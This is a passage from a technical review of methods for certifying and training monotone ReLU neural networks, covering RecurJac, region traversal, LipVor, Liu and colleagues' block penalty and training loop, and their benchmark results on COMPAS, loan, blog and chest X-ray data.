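Approximate tests can look across blocks with much less computation. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) introduced a polynomial-time algorithm that computes lower and upper bounds on every slope of a network over a region around a chosen input. If the lower bounds for all the monotone features are non-negative, the network is monotone in that region.

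RecurJac first bounds every neuron's weighted sum to sort the neurons into always on, always off, and undecided. It then works backwards from the output, as backpropagation does, but with an interval for each slope. If the slope at an undecided neuron has a known sign, the signs of the weights determine whether switching that neuron on or off gives the lower result. RecurJac can then fix the neuron's state and multiply the weights before and after it. If the slope could have either sign, RecurJac uses the worse end of the interval. Applying the same step to the merged weights, layer after layer, keeps more of the cancellation between paths than multiplying intervals would.

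The cancellation network from the previous section shows the advantage. The block test rejects it because one interface neuron falls as x rises. Suppose we add 2 to both interface values and subtract 4 at the end, so both neurons are always on. The output then has a slope of 1 in each interface neuron. The hidden neuron ReLU(x − ½) feeds them with weights −2 and 2, so the output's slope in that neuron is −2 + 2 = 0, and it doesn't matter whether the neuron is on or off. The remaining slope is 1, so the network passes the cross-block test.

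RecurJac is sound but not complete, because it assumes each undecided neuron can be on or off independently of the others. For the function ReLU(x − ¼) − ReLU(x − ½) on the interval from 0 to 1, it allows the second neuron to be on alone and gives a lower bound of −1 on the slope. The exact solver finds the true minimum slope, 0.

If every neuron is undecided, the test is equivalent to the sign check. Any path with a negative product makes it fail, because the bound must cover the case where only the neurons on that path are on. RecurJac can be applied to the whole unit box, which is the set of points within ½ of the centre in every coordinate. But ordinary training tends to produce many negative paths and can leave nearly all neurons undecided over the whole box, and RecurJac would probably fail on such networks.

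Splitting the input box into smaller boxes helps because more neurons are then always on or always off within each one. But with 13 inputs, halving every side produces 8,192 boxes, and halving again produces about 67 million. Zhang and colleagues used the method mainly on neighbourhoods of single images.

Shi and colleagues tightened the bounds. When the slope s at an undecided neuron lies between a negative L and a positive U, RecurJac knows only that zs lies between L and U. They replaced these constants with two sloping lines:

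$$\frac{L(U-s)}{U-L} \;\le\; zs \;\le\; \frac{U(s-L)}{U-L}.$$

They proved that no other straight lines give tighter bounds. The new bounds depend on s, so they also carry information from one layer to the next. Their method can also use branch and bound, splitting an undecided neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case. As they describe it, a split leaves the ranges of the other neurons unchanged, so the bounds can still include combinations that no input produces, and the method is not complete.

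They tried it on monotonicity with the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from census records whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 test records, they varied one feature between its lowest and highest values in the data and kept the others fixed. The table shows the share of records for which each method proved that the predicted chance of a high income rises throughout:

| Feature | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
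|---|---:|---:|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Years of education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours worked per week | 95% | 98% |

Each success proves monotonicity along an entire line of inputs, which plotting points cannot do. But the lines all pass through test records, so the proofs don't cover a full neighbourhood of each record, let alone the whole box. They would miss a joint violation like the one in the COMPAS example. The low figures don't measure how often the method fails to certify true monotonicity, since the network may have violated it for many of these people.

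### Visiting every region

*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) also lists regions, but does so by moving from one to the next. The algorithm starts at a chosen input and records which neurons are on. This pattern defines a region bounded by creases. To find neighbouring regions, it flips one neuron at a time and uses a linear program to check whether any input produces the new pattern. It then repeats the search from each neighbour until no unvisited regions are left. In deeper networks, it goes through the regions of the first hidden layer and searches inside each for the regions of the next layer.

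The network is linear on each region, so checking monotonicity there only requires looking at the signs of its slopes. In one example, a network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons has 91 regions in a square, compared with the maximum of 211 that 20 lines could make. The output should fall from left to right, but one region in the part of the square that was checked violates this requirement.

Xu and colleagues prove that, for any closed convex set, the search reaches every region that overlaps it. The test is therefore complete, and it can cover the whole box. It can stop at the first violation, but proving that a network is monotone requires visiting every region, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. To save time, the algorithm first discards neurons whose creases don't cross the set, which helps most when the set is small. Xu and colleagues recommend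 the algorithm for small sets around particular inputs. A COMPAS network with hundreds of neurons could have far too many regions for a search of the whole box.

### Covering the box with balls

LipVor, from Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela (2024), in *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks*, doesn't need to know which neurons are on. Suppose the slope in a monotone feature is g(p) > 0 at a point p, and suppose we know that the slope can't change by more than Λ per unit of distance. Then it is positive everywhere within a distance of

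$$\delta = \frac{g(p)}{\Lambda}$$

from p. If balls of this kind around finitely many points cover the box, the network is monotone on the whole box.

Checking directly whether balls cover a box is awkward in many dimensions. LipVor instead divides the box into Voronoi cells, each containing the points closer to one test point than to any other. If every ball reaches the farthest corner of its own cell, the balls cover the box. The algorithm is sound and its guarantee applies to the whole box, unlike a test that evaluates slopes at data points without bounding how the slopes change between those points.

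This doesn't work for ReLU networks, because their slopes jump at creases, so no finite Λ exists. It suits smooth activations, for which Polo-Molina and colleagues derive a value of Λ from the weights. They describe Liu and colleagues' method as limited to piecewise linear activations, but the appendix to Liu and colleagues' paper includes a version for smooth activations.

LipVor can't certify a network whose slope is zero anywhere in the box, because the ball at such a point has radius zero and the balls around nearby points never reach it. It therefore can't certify a risk score with a flat stretch, even though the definition of monotonicity allows one. The number of balls needed also grows quickly with the number of inputs. If the slope is never above 0.1 and Λ is 1, no ball has a radius above 0.1. Covering a unit square then takes at least 32 balls, and covering a unit box with 13 inputs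 takes more than 10¹³.

### Where to cut

Cutting a network into single layers is also the usual quick way to bound its Lipschitz constant. We find the most that each layer can stretch a change in its input, and multiply the results. The product is a valid upper bound but a very loose one, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. For Jordan and Dimakis's networks on synthetic data, it overestimated the true constant by 997 per cent on average. In Shi and colleagues' experiments on the image dataset CIFAR-10, it was 92 times their own bound for a four-layer network and 348 times for a six-layer one. The block test doesn't accumulate errors in this way, because if every block passes, the whole network is monotone, however many blocks it has. But if even one block fails, we get no certificate, while a loose Lipschitz bound may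 still be useful.

Work on output ranges gives better evidence on where to cut. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks Using Mixed Monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) bounds a function using the range of its slopes. For example, if a function of one input has slopes between −1 and 3, it can't fall by more than 1 per unit of input, so its value at the lower end of an interval minus the interval's length is a lower bound. With several inputs, the method chooses one end of each input's interval according to which sign of slope dominates, then corrects for slopes of the other sign. In related work, Fingerhut and colleagues (2026) train networks to be mixed-monotone, so that verification needs no set propagation.

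Meyer applies the bound to every run of consecutive layers, from single layers up to the whole network. A network with L layers has L(L + 1)/2 such runs, which is 10 for a four-layer network. Splitting the network into shorter runs makes the slope ranges more accurate, but each cut discards information about how neurons vary together. Neither the finest nor the coarsest split is always best, so Meyer computes an interval from each run and takes the intersection. The result is at least as tight as the interval from any single split with this method.

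This trade-off exists because the slope ranges are approximate. With an exact monotonicity test, merging two neighbouring blocks can never lose a certificate, because if both blocks are monotone, so is their combination, and the test will certify it. Merging can also gain certificates, as it does for networks with cancellation or unreachable interface values. The only reason to split the network is then the time it takes to solve the larger program.

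It would therefore make sense to test the blocks separately first and, if one fails, to merge it with a neighbour and test the merged block before retraining. The deep networks in the 2020 experiments had only two blocks, so merging would have meant checking the whole network. For the COMPAS network with 200, 20 and 200 neurons, checking the whole network takes four programs with up to 420 binary variables each, while checking the blocks separately takes 50 programs with at most 200 each.

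## How the penalty on each block works during training

When a block fails the test, Liu and colleagues keep the test the same and retrain the network with a penalty on the negative slopes of every block. The penalty steers training towards networks that the block test can certify.

### The penalty and the training loop

For a single function f on a box, the penalty is

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{\ell} \max\Big(0,\,-\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_\ell}\Big)^2\Big],$$

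where ℓ runs over the monotone features and the average is over points x spread uniformly over the box. A slope of −1 in one feature throughout a tenth of the box therefore costs 0.1. Each feature has its own term, so a steep rise in one can't hide a fall in another, as it could in the earlier penalty by Gupta and colleagues.

For a deep network with blocks g₁, …, g_K, the block penalty is the sum

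$$\tilde R(f) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} R(g_k),$$

and training minimises L(f) + λR̃(f), where L is the ordinary training loss and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The formula for R assumes one output. For a block with several, the natural extension is to add up the terms for every pair of a monotone input and a monotone output, the same pairs that the solver checks. Each block has its own box, so the sample points for the second block are made-up interface values that the first block may never produce.

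The whole procedure, Algorithm 1 in the paper, is short:

1. Start with a randomly initialised network and λ = 1.
2. Train until the loss stops improving.
3. Run the exact check from the third section on every block.
4. If every block passes, return the network. Otherwise multiply λ by 10 and go back to step 2.

The algorithm doesn't specify whether retraining continues from the current weights or starts from new ones. The default learning rate is 0.005, but training can fail at that rate when λ is large, in which case Liu and colleagues lower the rate until training succeeds. Multiplying λ by 10 can overshoot the smallest sufficient penalty, since a network that fails at λ = 10 and passes at λ = 100 might have passed at 20.

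### Why the penalty applies to blocks

A penalty on the slope of the whole network would discourage violations more directly, but the trained network might still fail the block test. The cancellation network computes y = x, so its slope is 1 everywhere and the whole-network penalty is 0. But its first block has a slope of −1 over half of the range, so the block penalty is ½.

To see what training can do about this, replace the weight 2 in that network with c:

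$$h_1 = x - c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12),\qquad h_2 = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12),\qquad y = h_1 + h_2 .$$

The output is x for every c from 0 to 2, while the block penalty is ½ max(0, c − 1)². Lowering c from 2 to 1 therefore removes the penalty without changing the output. Gradient descent can make this change in small steps. The penalty reduces the weight in h₁, which makes the output slightly too high above x = ½, and the ordinary loss corrects this error partly by reducing the weight in h₂. At c = 1, h₁ rises to ½ and stays there, h₂ supplies the rest of the increase, and both blocks pass the check.

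Fingerhut and colleagues use training in a similar way for a different kind of certificate. They write a network as the difference of two monotone networks, which gives a guaranteed output range from the values at two corners of the input box. The range depends on how the network splits the function. For example, 1 − |x − 1| has a true range of 0 to 1 on the interval from 0 to 2. Splitting it into x minus 2max(x − 1, 0) gives a guaranteed range of −2 to 2, while splitting it into min(x, 1) minus max(x − 1, 0) gives −1 to 1, the smallest range that any such split can give. They add the size of the guaranteed range to the training loss, and in their experiments it came within 0.5 per cent of the theoretical minimum. They can calculate it exactly from two evaluations of each subnetwork, whereas the block penalty has to rely on samples.

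The block test is as incomplete after retraining as before, and still rejects the network with c = 2 even though that network is monotone. The block penalty also does not help a lender certify a model already in use, because retraining produces a different model, whose predictions may differ. To certify the existing model, the lender would need one of the tests that analyze blocks together.

The penalty also counts harmless slopes. The network with unreachable inputs has a block penalty of 0.28, all of it from interface values that never occur, and the hidden fall network has a penalty of 0.125 for a fall that the next ReLU removes. Removing these slopes during training may reduce accuracy. If the solver can handle the whole network at once, a whole-network penalty is probably better, since it counts only real violations.

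### What the samples miss

Nobody can compute R exactly during training, so Liu and colleagues estimate it from 1,024 new random points at each step. They argue that the points together cover the input domain well because training takes thousands of steps.

Sampling points this way is reasonable for large violations. If a violation fills a thousandth of the box, about 64 per cent of the steps include at least one point inside it. If it fills a millionth, a point lands there about once in a thousand steps. The tiny corner of the 13-input box in the first section will almost certainly never contain a sampled point, so the exact check after training is still necessary.

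Sampling gets much harder as the number of inputs grows. With 20 inputs, halving every side of a box gives about a million cells, so 1,024 points can fall in at most 0.1% of them in one step. With the 276 features of the blog dataset, there are about 10⁸³ cells.

Liu and colleagues limit the dimension in two ways. They fix the interface at 20 neurons. For high-dimensional data such as the blog dataset, they also add a linear layer that compresses the non-monotone features to 10 numbers, and train it with the rest of the network. The first block then has 18 inputs, 8 of them monotone. The compression can't break monotonicity, because the monotone features bypass it, but the other 268 features can affect the prediction only through 10 weighted sums. The narrow interface makes the penalty usable and also keeps the number of solver programs down, but both the interface and the compression limit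 what the network can compute.

There is another problem, which more samples don't solve. Consider

$$f(x) = x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-r), \qquad 0\le x\le 1,$$

which falls with slope −1 from x = r onwards. Its penalty is 1 − r, so moving the crease to the right reduces it. But a small change in r doesn't change the slope at any sample point away from the crease. Backpropagation therefore gives a gradient of zero for r, although the true derivative of the penalty is −1. The penalty can reduce the weight 2, but only the ordinary loss can move the crease.

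Liu and colleagues use the theory of stochastic gradient descent to argue that training should minimise the objective well. The standard theory assumes that the sampled gradients are correct on average, but the gradients for the positions of ReLU creases are not. This weakens their argument, though training can still work in practice.

### The margin

Recall that without a margin, training always left Liu and colleagues with a lowest slope slightly below zero. A model with a single slope s shows why. Suppose the data favour a slope of −1, so that the ordinary loss is (s + 1)². With the penalty, the total loss for negative s is

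$$(s+1)^2 + \lambda s^2,$$

and its minimum is at s = −1/(1 + λ). This is negative for every λ, however large, because the squared penalty becomes very weak as the slope approaches zero.

The remedy is to penalise slopes below some small positive number b, not just those below zero. The paper prints the new term as max(b, −slope)², but this doesn't do the job. For every slope above −b it equals b², a constant, so it has no gradient for slopes between −b and 0, which are violations. Replacing it with max(0, b − slope)² gives the intended effect. In the model with one slope and b = 0.02, training to the minimum gives these slopes:

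| λ | No margin | max(b, −slope)² | max(0, b − slope)² |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −0.500 | −0.500 | −0.490 |
| 10 | −0.091 | −0.091 | −0.073 |
| 100 | −0.010 | −0.020 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.020 | 0.019 |

The printed formula is probably a misprint, because training with it gets stuck at −b and would never pass the test. With the margin, the lowest slopes that Liu and colleagues reported were all above zero. The printed formula gives training no reason to push them above zero, while the corrected one tends to leave them slightly positive.

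A margin also prevents training from driving the block penalty to zero just by rescaling the weights. Suppose we divide both interface values of the cancellation network by 10 and multiply the second block's weights by 10. The network computes the same function, and its first block still falls over half of the range. But the slope there is now −0.1 instead of −1, so the block penalty drops from 0.5 to 0.005. Training could keep shrinking the penalty this way without getting any closer to a certificate. With a margin, shrinking all the first block's slopes towards zero can't eliminate the penalty, because a slope of zero still gives a penalty of b².

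The margin can also help with reversed signs. To pass the test, that network needs the slopes of both blocks to change from −1 to positive, and on the way it becomes flat. Without a margin, a sufficiently heavy penalty can shrink both slopes to zero, where training stalls because the penalty is gone and changing either slope alone leaves the product at zero. The network would then be certified, but its output would not depend on its input. A margin keeps pushing both slopes up towards b, and once they are positive the ordinary loss can increase them further.

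The drawback is a small penalty on flat stretches, which the definition of monotonicity allows. The maximum of two warning signs, for example, is monotone but always has a slope of 0 in one of its inputs, so it would receive a penalty of b².

### Why a larger λ can help

One reviewer of the paper by Liu and colleagues doubted that raising λ made sense. If training ends with a sampled penalty of exactly zero and the solver still finds a violation, multiplying the penalty by a larger λ still gives zero, so the same weights would remain just as good a solution. The reviewer thought increasing the number of samples would make more sense.

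Liu and colleagues replied that they drew 512 new points at every step (the published paper gives 1,024). The reviewer accepted this and raised the paper's score, adding that increasing λ would have made no sense if the points had stayed the same throughout training. The conference's summary of the reviews included a request to explain in the main text that they estimate the penalty from samples, and the published version includes this explanation.

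The objection does apply to methods that use a fixed set of points. *GC-ART* (2026), which learns brightness curves for image recognition, penalises any fall in the curve from one point to the next on a fixed grid of 32. If the curve dips and recovers between two grid points, the penalty for that dip is zero for any λ. The paper acknowledges that its penalty doesn't guarantee monotonicity.

With new points at every step, we can work out what λ does. Take a region that contains a share p of the box and a share q of the training data, and suppose again that the data there favour a slope of −1. The part of the loss that depends on the slope s in this region is, on average,

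$$q(s+1)^2 + \lambda p\,\max(0,\,b-s)^2 .$$

At the minimum, s is non-negative only if

$$\lambda \ge \frac{q}{p\,b}.$$

So λ must be large when violations fill little of the box but affect many records. If a region holds 10 per cent of the data in 0.01 per cent of the box, and b = 0.02, then λ must be at least 50,000. If λ starts at 1, the algorithm reaches that level on its fifth increase.

Using more samples per step would make the estimates less noisy, but it wouldn't change the average penalty, and so wouldn't change this threshold. More samples help mainly in regions with little data, where little opposes the penalty and the samples only need to land on the violation often enough. Taking more samples, as the reviewer suggests, is therefore useful alongside a larger λ but can't replace it.

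A large λ also makes the gradient jump suddenly when a point lands in a rare violation, because that point's contribution is multiplied by λ. These jumps may be why training at the default learning rate sometimes failed.

### Whether the loop must end

Two reviewers asked whether training is guaranteed to produce a network that passes. Liu and colleagues replied that the solution eventually becomes monotone if λ goes to infinity and the estimate of R is accurate enough. Neither their reply nor the published paper contains a proof.

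Even under ideal conditions, the argument gives less than the test needs. Suppose training finds the best possible weights for the loss with the corrected margin, and let C be the extra ordinary loss of a network whose block slopes are all at least b, compared with the lowest loss any network of that size can reach. The average penalty can then be at most C/λ, or the other network would have been better. Every point with a negative slope costs more than b², so the violations fill at most a share

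$$\frac{C}{\lambda b^2}$$

of any block's box. With C = 0.01, b = 0.02 and λ = 10,000, the limit is 0.25 per cent. The limit shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero, and the block test fails if any violation is left. *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* derives a similar bound for penalties in general and likewise notes that it is loose.

Training may not find the best weights, because it can stop in a poor local minimum and its gradients don't account for moving creases. The loop might therefore run forever or end with a nearly constant network that passes but predicts badly.

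The evidence that the training process usually ends is experimental. Liu and colleagues told the reviewers that every network whose performance they reported had passed the check. They didn't report how many rounds of training this took or the final values of λ, so it's hard to tell how close any of the runs came to failing.

The paper plots the lowest slope against λ on both COMPAS and the chest X-ray data, for a network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons and one with three hidden layers. It reports that the lowest slope "generally" rose as λ went from 1 to 10,000. That wording allows for exceptions, so a larger λ doesn't guarantee a higher lowest slope in the next run.

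### New seeds before a larger λ

In the instructions published with their code, Liu and colleagues say that a small λ usually gives the best results but makes it harder to get a certified network. They therefore recommend trying several random seeds, which change the starting point and the samples, before increasing λ. Algorithm 1 does not include this step.

Trying several seeds makes sense if failures often come from bad starting points. A network that starts with reversed signs may need a strong push to get past the flat stage, while another seed may start with the right signs. Each seed requires a full training run and a round of checks.

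Trying many seeds doesn't make the final certificate less reliable, because the solver's proof doesn't depend on how many networks failed before. A statistical guarantee, however, weakens when it has to cover more networks. *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* tested each network on 10,000 random points and concluded, with 95 per cent confidence, that violations filled at most 0.19 per cent of the box for any one network trained with its best method. For the same confidence about all 40 of those networks at once, the limit rises to 0.27 per cent.

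Another reviewer pointed out that the smallest λ that works depends on the network's size and shape, which makes it hard to choose both λ and the architecture. For each dataset, Liu and colleagues used validation data to choose among six networks, with one or three hidden layers and widths of 40, 100 or 200. Each network may need its own series of seeds and increases in λ.

The certificate provides a clear stopping point. *DIM* (2025), a later penalty method without a certificate, tries six values of λ between 0 and 1. It picks the one with the lowest validation error among those that don't significantly reduce the share of neighbouring predictions in the expected order. This balances accuracy against monotonicity, and the chosen network may still violate the monotonicity requirement.

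### Where later work puts the samples

Uniformly random points match real data poorly. With 20 inputs, 88 per cent of these points have at least one coordinate within 5 per cent of an edge of the box, while most applicants are probably not extreme in any input. But a penalty applied only at the data points leaves the rest of the box unchecked. *Monotonicity Regularization* therefore mixes training examples with random points to fill the space between them, which enforces monotonicity in a much larger region.

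*Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* compared several choices of points for computing the penalty, with λ held equal. It studied federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data, on six tasks including COMPAS. The penalty was the same squared negative slope, applied to the whole network. On every task, at five values of λ from 0.1 to 100, adding 64 uniform points to each batch of data points left fewer violations across the box than using data points alone.

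The location of the points mattered more than their number. Replacing the 64 uniform points with 64 more data points increased the violated share of the box in 34 of 40 paired runs at λ = 10, and in 33 of 40 at λ = 100. Doubling the data points without adding uniform ones had no clear benefit.

Uniform points alone, the choice that Liu and colleagues made, worked well across the box but badly near the data. The table shows the share of COMPAS test records at which the network still violated a rule:

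| Penalty points | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uniform only | 32% | 22% |
| Data and uniform | 8% | 2% |

This fits the condition on λ above, since the uniform penalty is weakest where the data are dense. Adding data points to the block penalty would be simple. For the second block, they would be the interface values that the training records produce. The network could then probably pass with a smaller λ.

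Mixing points did not help in this study, but that is weak evidence against *Monotonicity Regularization*. The study mixed only pairs of data points, so its samples stayed within the region spanned by the data, whereas the earlier method also uses random points.

The best results across the box came from searching for violations during training. Every five rounds, the algorithm drew 20,000 random points for each rule, kept those with the most negative slopes and moved them to find worse points nearby. It then added the confirmed violations, with slightly shifted copies, to the penalty points. This kept violations low with a λ 10 to 100 times smaller.

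Block training could do the same with little extra computation. When a block fails, the solver has usually found a point with a negative slope, but Algorithm 1 uses only the fact that the block failed. Adding that point and its neighbours to the next round's samples would apply the penalty at a violation that random sampling may have missed. In a later block, the point may be an interface value that no input produces, but the block must still be monotone there to pass.

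Even with this search, the study couldn't certify any of its penalised networks on any rule. On the networks trained with counterexamples, it found violations for 63 per cent of the rules it checked, and its verifier could not decide the rest within 30 seconds each. The violations were rare but not tiny, with slopes between −0.10 and −0.19. The training used no margin, no block penalty and no loop that continued until a network passed. The study suggests that training aimed at certification, as in Liu and colleagues' method, might change the result, but it did not test this.

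## What the training experiments found

Liu and colleagues obtained certified networks from their training loop and compared the networks' accuracy with that of six other methods that guarantee monotonicity.

### Four datasets, three runs each

The experiments used four datasets: COMPAS, the Lending Club loans (called Loan Defaulter), Blog Feedback and Chest X-Ray. In Blog Feedback, the task is to predict how many comments a blog post will receive in the next 24 hours. Liu and colleagues excluded the 10% of posts with the most comments because a few extreme values would have dominated the error. In Chest X-Ray, the task is to detect disease from an image and four other features. The predicted risk must not fall as the patient's age or number of follow-up examinations increases.

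The test sets contain 1,235 people for COMPAS, 6,968 blog posts, 70,212 loans and 1,122 X-rays. Liu and colleagues kept a fifth of the training data for validation and averaged their results over three runs.

Among the competing methods, isotonic regression fits the best values that respect the required order, XGBoost builds a monotone model from decision trees, and Crystal combines many small look-up tables. The others were a deep lattice network, a min-max network like Sill's, and a network with non-negative weights and the same structure as the certified one. The table gives test accuracy, except for Blog Feedback, where it gives the root mean squared error, so lower is better:

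| Method | COMPAS | Blog Feedback | Loan Defaulter | Chest X-Ray |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Isotonic regression | 67.6% | 0.203 | 62.1% | – |
| XGBoost | 68.5 ± 0.1% | 0.176 ± 0.005 | 63.7 ± 0.1% | 64.4 ± 0.4% |
| Crystal | 66.3 ± 0.1% | 0.164 ± 0.002 | 65.0 ± 0.1% | 65.3 ± 0.1% |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9 ± 0.3% | 0.161 ± 0.001 | 65.1 ± 0.2% | 65.4 ± 0.1% |
| Min-max network | 67.8 ± 0.1% | 0.163 ± 0.001 | 64.9 ± 0.1% | 64.3 ± 0.6% |
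| Non-negative weights | 67.3 ± 0.9% | 0.168 ± 0.001 | 65.1 ± 0.1% | 64.7 ± 1.6% |
| Certified network | 68.8 ± 0.2% | 0.158 ± 0.001 | 65.2 ± 0.1% | 66.3 ± 1.0% |

The certified networks had the best average on all four datasets, but mostly by small margins. On COMPAS, they classified about 11 more people correctly than the deep lattice network and about four more than XGBoost. The ± figures cover the variation between runs, but not the chance variation from which people were in the test set. If two equally good models disagree on a tenth of the COMPAS test records, the difference between their measured accuracies has a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, which is as large as the certified networks' lead over the deep lattice network. On Loan Defaulter, the same calculation gives 0.12 points, and the lead is 0.1.

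A reviewer of the paper by Liu and colleagues made a similar objection. The reviewer saw no statistical advantage over the deep lattice network on Loan Defaulter or Chest X-Ray, and doubted error bars based on three runs. The result is clearest on Blog Feedback, where the method's error was 2 per cent lower than the deep lattice network's and 6 per cent lower than with non-negative weights. Both gaps are at least three times the spread between runs.

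The same reviewer asked how the authors had tuned the competing methods. The question matters most for XGBoost, which trailed by 1.5 points on the loan data. Tan cites a systematic benchmark on standard credit data in which deep networks did no better than gradient boosting, the family of methods that includes XGBoost. Better tuning might have closed some of the gap.

### Where the Chest X-Ray lead came from

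Liu and colleagues extracted features from the Chest X-Ray images with ResNet-18, a network already trained to classify ordinary photographs. XGBoost, Crystal and the deep lattice network used these features unchanged. For their own method, Liu and colleagues continued to train ResNet-18 together with the certified network.

Freezing ResNet-18 lowered the method's accuracy from 66.3 to 62.3 per cent, below every competitor in the table. The deep lattice network reached 65.4 per cent with frozen features. The method's lead therefore came from the extra image training, and is little evidence of how well the certified part of the model performs.

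Liu and colleagues also fitted 27 made-up functions of two inputs, and their networks had a lower average error than deep lattice networks or networks with non-negative weights. Each function included a multiple of (x − ½)³, which curves downwards below ½ and upwards above it. The ReLU networks with non-negative weights are convex, so they couldn't fit the downward curve below ½.

### Negative paths

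Liu and colleagues counted the paths in four trained networks. In one of them, 42,972 of 100,000 paths were negative. About half would be negative if the signs were random, so training with the penalty fell far short of removing the negative paths.

The two networks with the most paths had a negative share of 43 per cent, compared with 28 and 29 per cent in the other two. Stacking blocks may explain the difference. The smaller networks have 400 and 160 paths, exactly what a COMPAS network with four monotone features and one hidden layer of 100 or 40 neurons would have. If so, each of them is a single block. A path through two blocks is negative when exactly one of its two halves is negative. If 29 per cent of the paths in each block are negative, and the signs in the two blocks are unrelated, the share for the whole network is

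$$2 \times 0.29 \times 0.71 \approx 0.41 .$$

That is close to the observed 43 per cent, so the blocks of the larger networks may have had about the same proportion of negative paths as the small networks.

Liu and colleagues conclude that their method "learns in a richer space of monotonic functions". The counts alone don't establish this, because networks without negative paths might compute the same functions.

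### What the second block added

Even the deepest networks had only two blocks. The clearest win in the 2020 results was on Blog Feedback, where the network with the best validation score had a single hidden layer of 40 neurons. That network could not be split into blocks, so the result is not evidence for or against checking blocks separately.

Liu and colleagues report validation scores for all six networks that they tried on each dataset. The table compares the best network of each depth:

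| Dataset | One hidden layer | Three hidden layers | Effect of depth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| COMPAS | 68.12% | 68.42% | 0.30 points better |
| Loan Defaulter | 65.03% | 65.15% | 0.12 points better |
| Chest X-Ray | 62.10% | 62.21% | 0.11 points better |
| Blog Feedback (error) | 0.1340 | 0.1371 | 2.3% more error |

A fifth of the COMPAS training data is 987 people, so the gain there is about three people. On Chest X-Ray, the gain is one image out of 897. The Chest X-Ray scores are also close to the test accuracy with ResNet-18 frozen, which suggests that Liu and colleagues chose the architecture with ResNet-18 frozen rather than with the full image training they used for the headline result.

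The effect of depth was less consistent among networks of the same width. On Loan Defaulter, three hidden layers did better than one at all three widths, by 0.09 to 0.37 points. On Chest X-Ray they did better at a width of 100 but worse at 40 and 200, and on Blog Feedback they did worse at every width. The largest gain from depth was 3.8 points, for COMPAS networks with a width of 40. But the single-layer network did unusually badly at that width, and a single hidden layer of 100 neurons did better than either 40-wide network.

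The deep and shallow networks also differed in size. According to the paper, the best deep COMPAS network had 23,112 parameters and the best shallow one 2,602, so some of the gain may have come from the extra parameters. These counts are hard to reproduce. A plain network with 13 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 20 and 200 neurons has 11,221 weights and biases, about half the reported 23,112. The code may include parts that the paper doesn't describe.

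Liu and colleagues also trained networks to tell two handwritten digits apart. Three convolutional layers reduced each image to two neurons, one for each digit, and a further hidden layer turned these into probabilities. They required each digit's probability to rise with its own neuron and fall with the other. The monotone networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones on clean images, and more accurate on images that an attacker had altered slightly. But the monotone part again had only one hidden layer, so these experiments didn't test splitting either.

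### The comparison nobody ran

Another reviewer noted that requiring every block to be monotone could restrict the network, and asked whether dropping this requirement would improve performance while requiring more computation. The published paper doesn't include this comparison. All of its deep networks used the block penalty and the block test, so their accuracy can't be compared with that of similar networks that only had to be monotone as a whole.

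A fair comparison would train two sets of networks with the same architecture, data and random seeds. One set would use the block penalty in training and the block test for certification. The other would use a penalty on the slopes of the whole network, and a whole-network program to certify it. The comparison could start with the smallest deep networks in the 2020 experiments, which have 100 hidden neurons, since a program with 100 binary variables may well be solvable.

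Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often the block test rejects a monotone network, but the same program could also be used for this. Each time a network failed the block test during training, we could check the whole network and count how often it passed.

The results also don't include a network trained without the monotonicity requirement, so we can't tell how much the requirement reduced accuracy on these datasets, or how much of that reduction came from checking the blocks separately.

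### Correcting predictions one at a time

Sivaraman and colleagues took a different approach in the same year, with a tool called COMET. It accepts any ReLU network, monotone or not, and corrects its predictions as they are made. For each new input x, a solver searches all inputs that are no higher than x in the monotone features and agree with it on everything else. The corrected prediction is the highest output it finds:

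$$f^{u}(x) = \max\{\, f(x') : x'_\alpha \le x_\alpha,\ x'_{\neg\alpha} = x_{\neg\alpha} \,\}.$$

Raising a monotone feature only enlarges the set of inputs to search, so the maximum over that set can't fall. The corrected function, called an envelope, is therefore always monotone. If the network was already monotone, the maximum is at x itself and the prediction doesn't change. So a monotone network that the block test wrongly rejects would keep all its predictions and need no retraining.

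COMET also adds the counterexamples it finds to the training data. This reduced the number of test counterexamples by 62 per cent on average, but usually not to zero, so the envelope is still necessary for a guarantee.

Sivaraman and colleagues used four datasets, none of which Liu and colleagues used, but they did include an unconstrained network. On the car data (Auto MPG), with three monotone features, the unconstrained network's mean squared error was 9.33, compared with 8.81 for COMET, 10.14 for a min-max network and 13.34 for a deep lattice network. On Boston house prices, requiring monotonicity in the crime rate reduced the error from 14.37 to 11.07. The spread between runs was large, at 3.22 for the unconstrained network on the car data, but there is no sign here that monotonicity made predictions worse.

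### Networks that are monotone by construction

Most later work avoids both certificates and corrections by designing networks that can't violate monotonicity. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2022) lets training adjust weights of either sign, but the first layer uses the absolute values of the weights on increasing features and minus the absolute values of those on decreasing features. Weights on the other features stay as they are, and all later layers use absolute values. Because the activation functions never decrease, each layer is a monotone block, and by the chain rule the whole network is monotone in the required directions for any setting of the weights. A single proof about the architecture replaces a solver run for each trained network, and training needs no monotonicity penalty.

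To avoid the convexity that comes with ReLU alone, Runje and Shankaranarayana use ReLU for some neurons in each layer, its reflection −ReLU(−y) for others, and a bounded S-shaped function for the rest.

Sartor and colleagues went further and let the sign of each weight choose the activation. For an activation σ that never decreases, their layer computes

$$W^{+}\sigma(x) + W^{-}\sigma(-x) + b,$$

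where W⁺ keeps the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. When x rises, σ(−x) falls or stays the same, and the negative weight turns any fall into a rise. The layer is therefore monotone even though the weights can have either sign, and nobody has to decide in advance which neurons get which activation.

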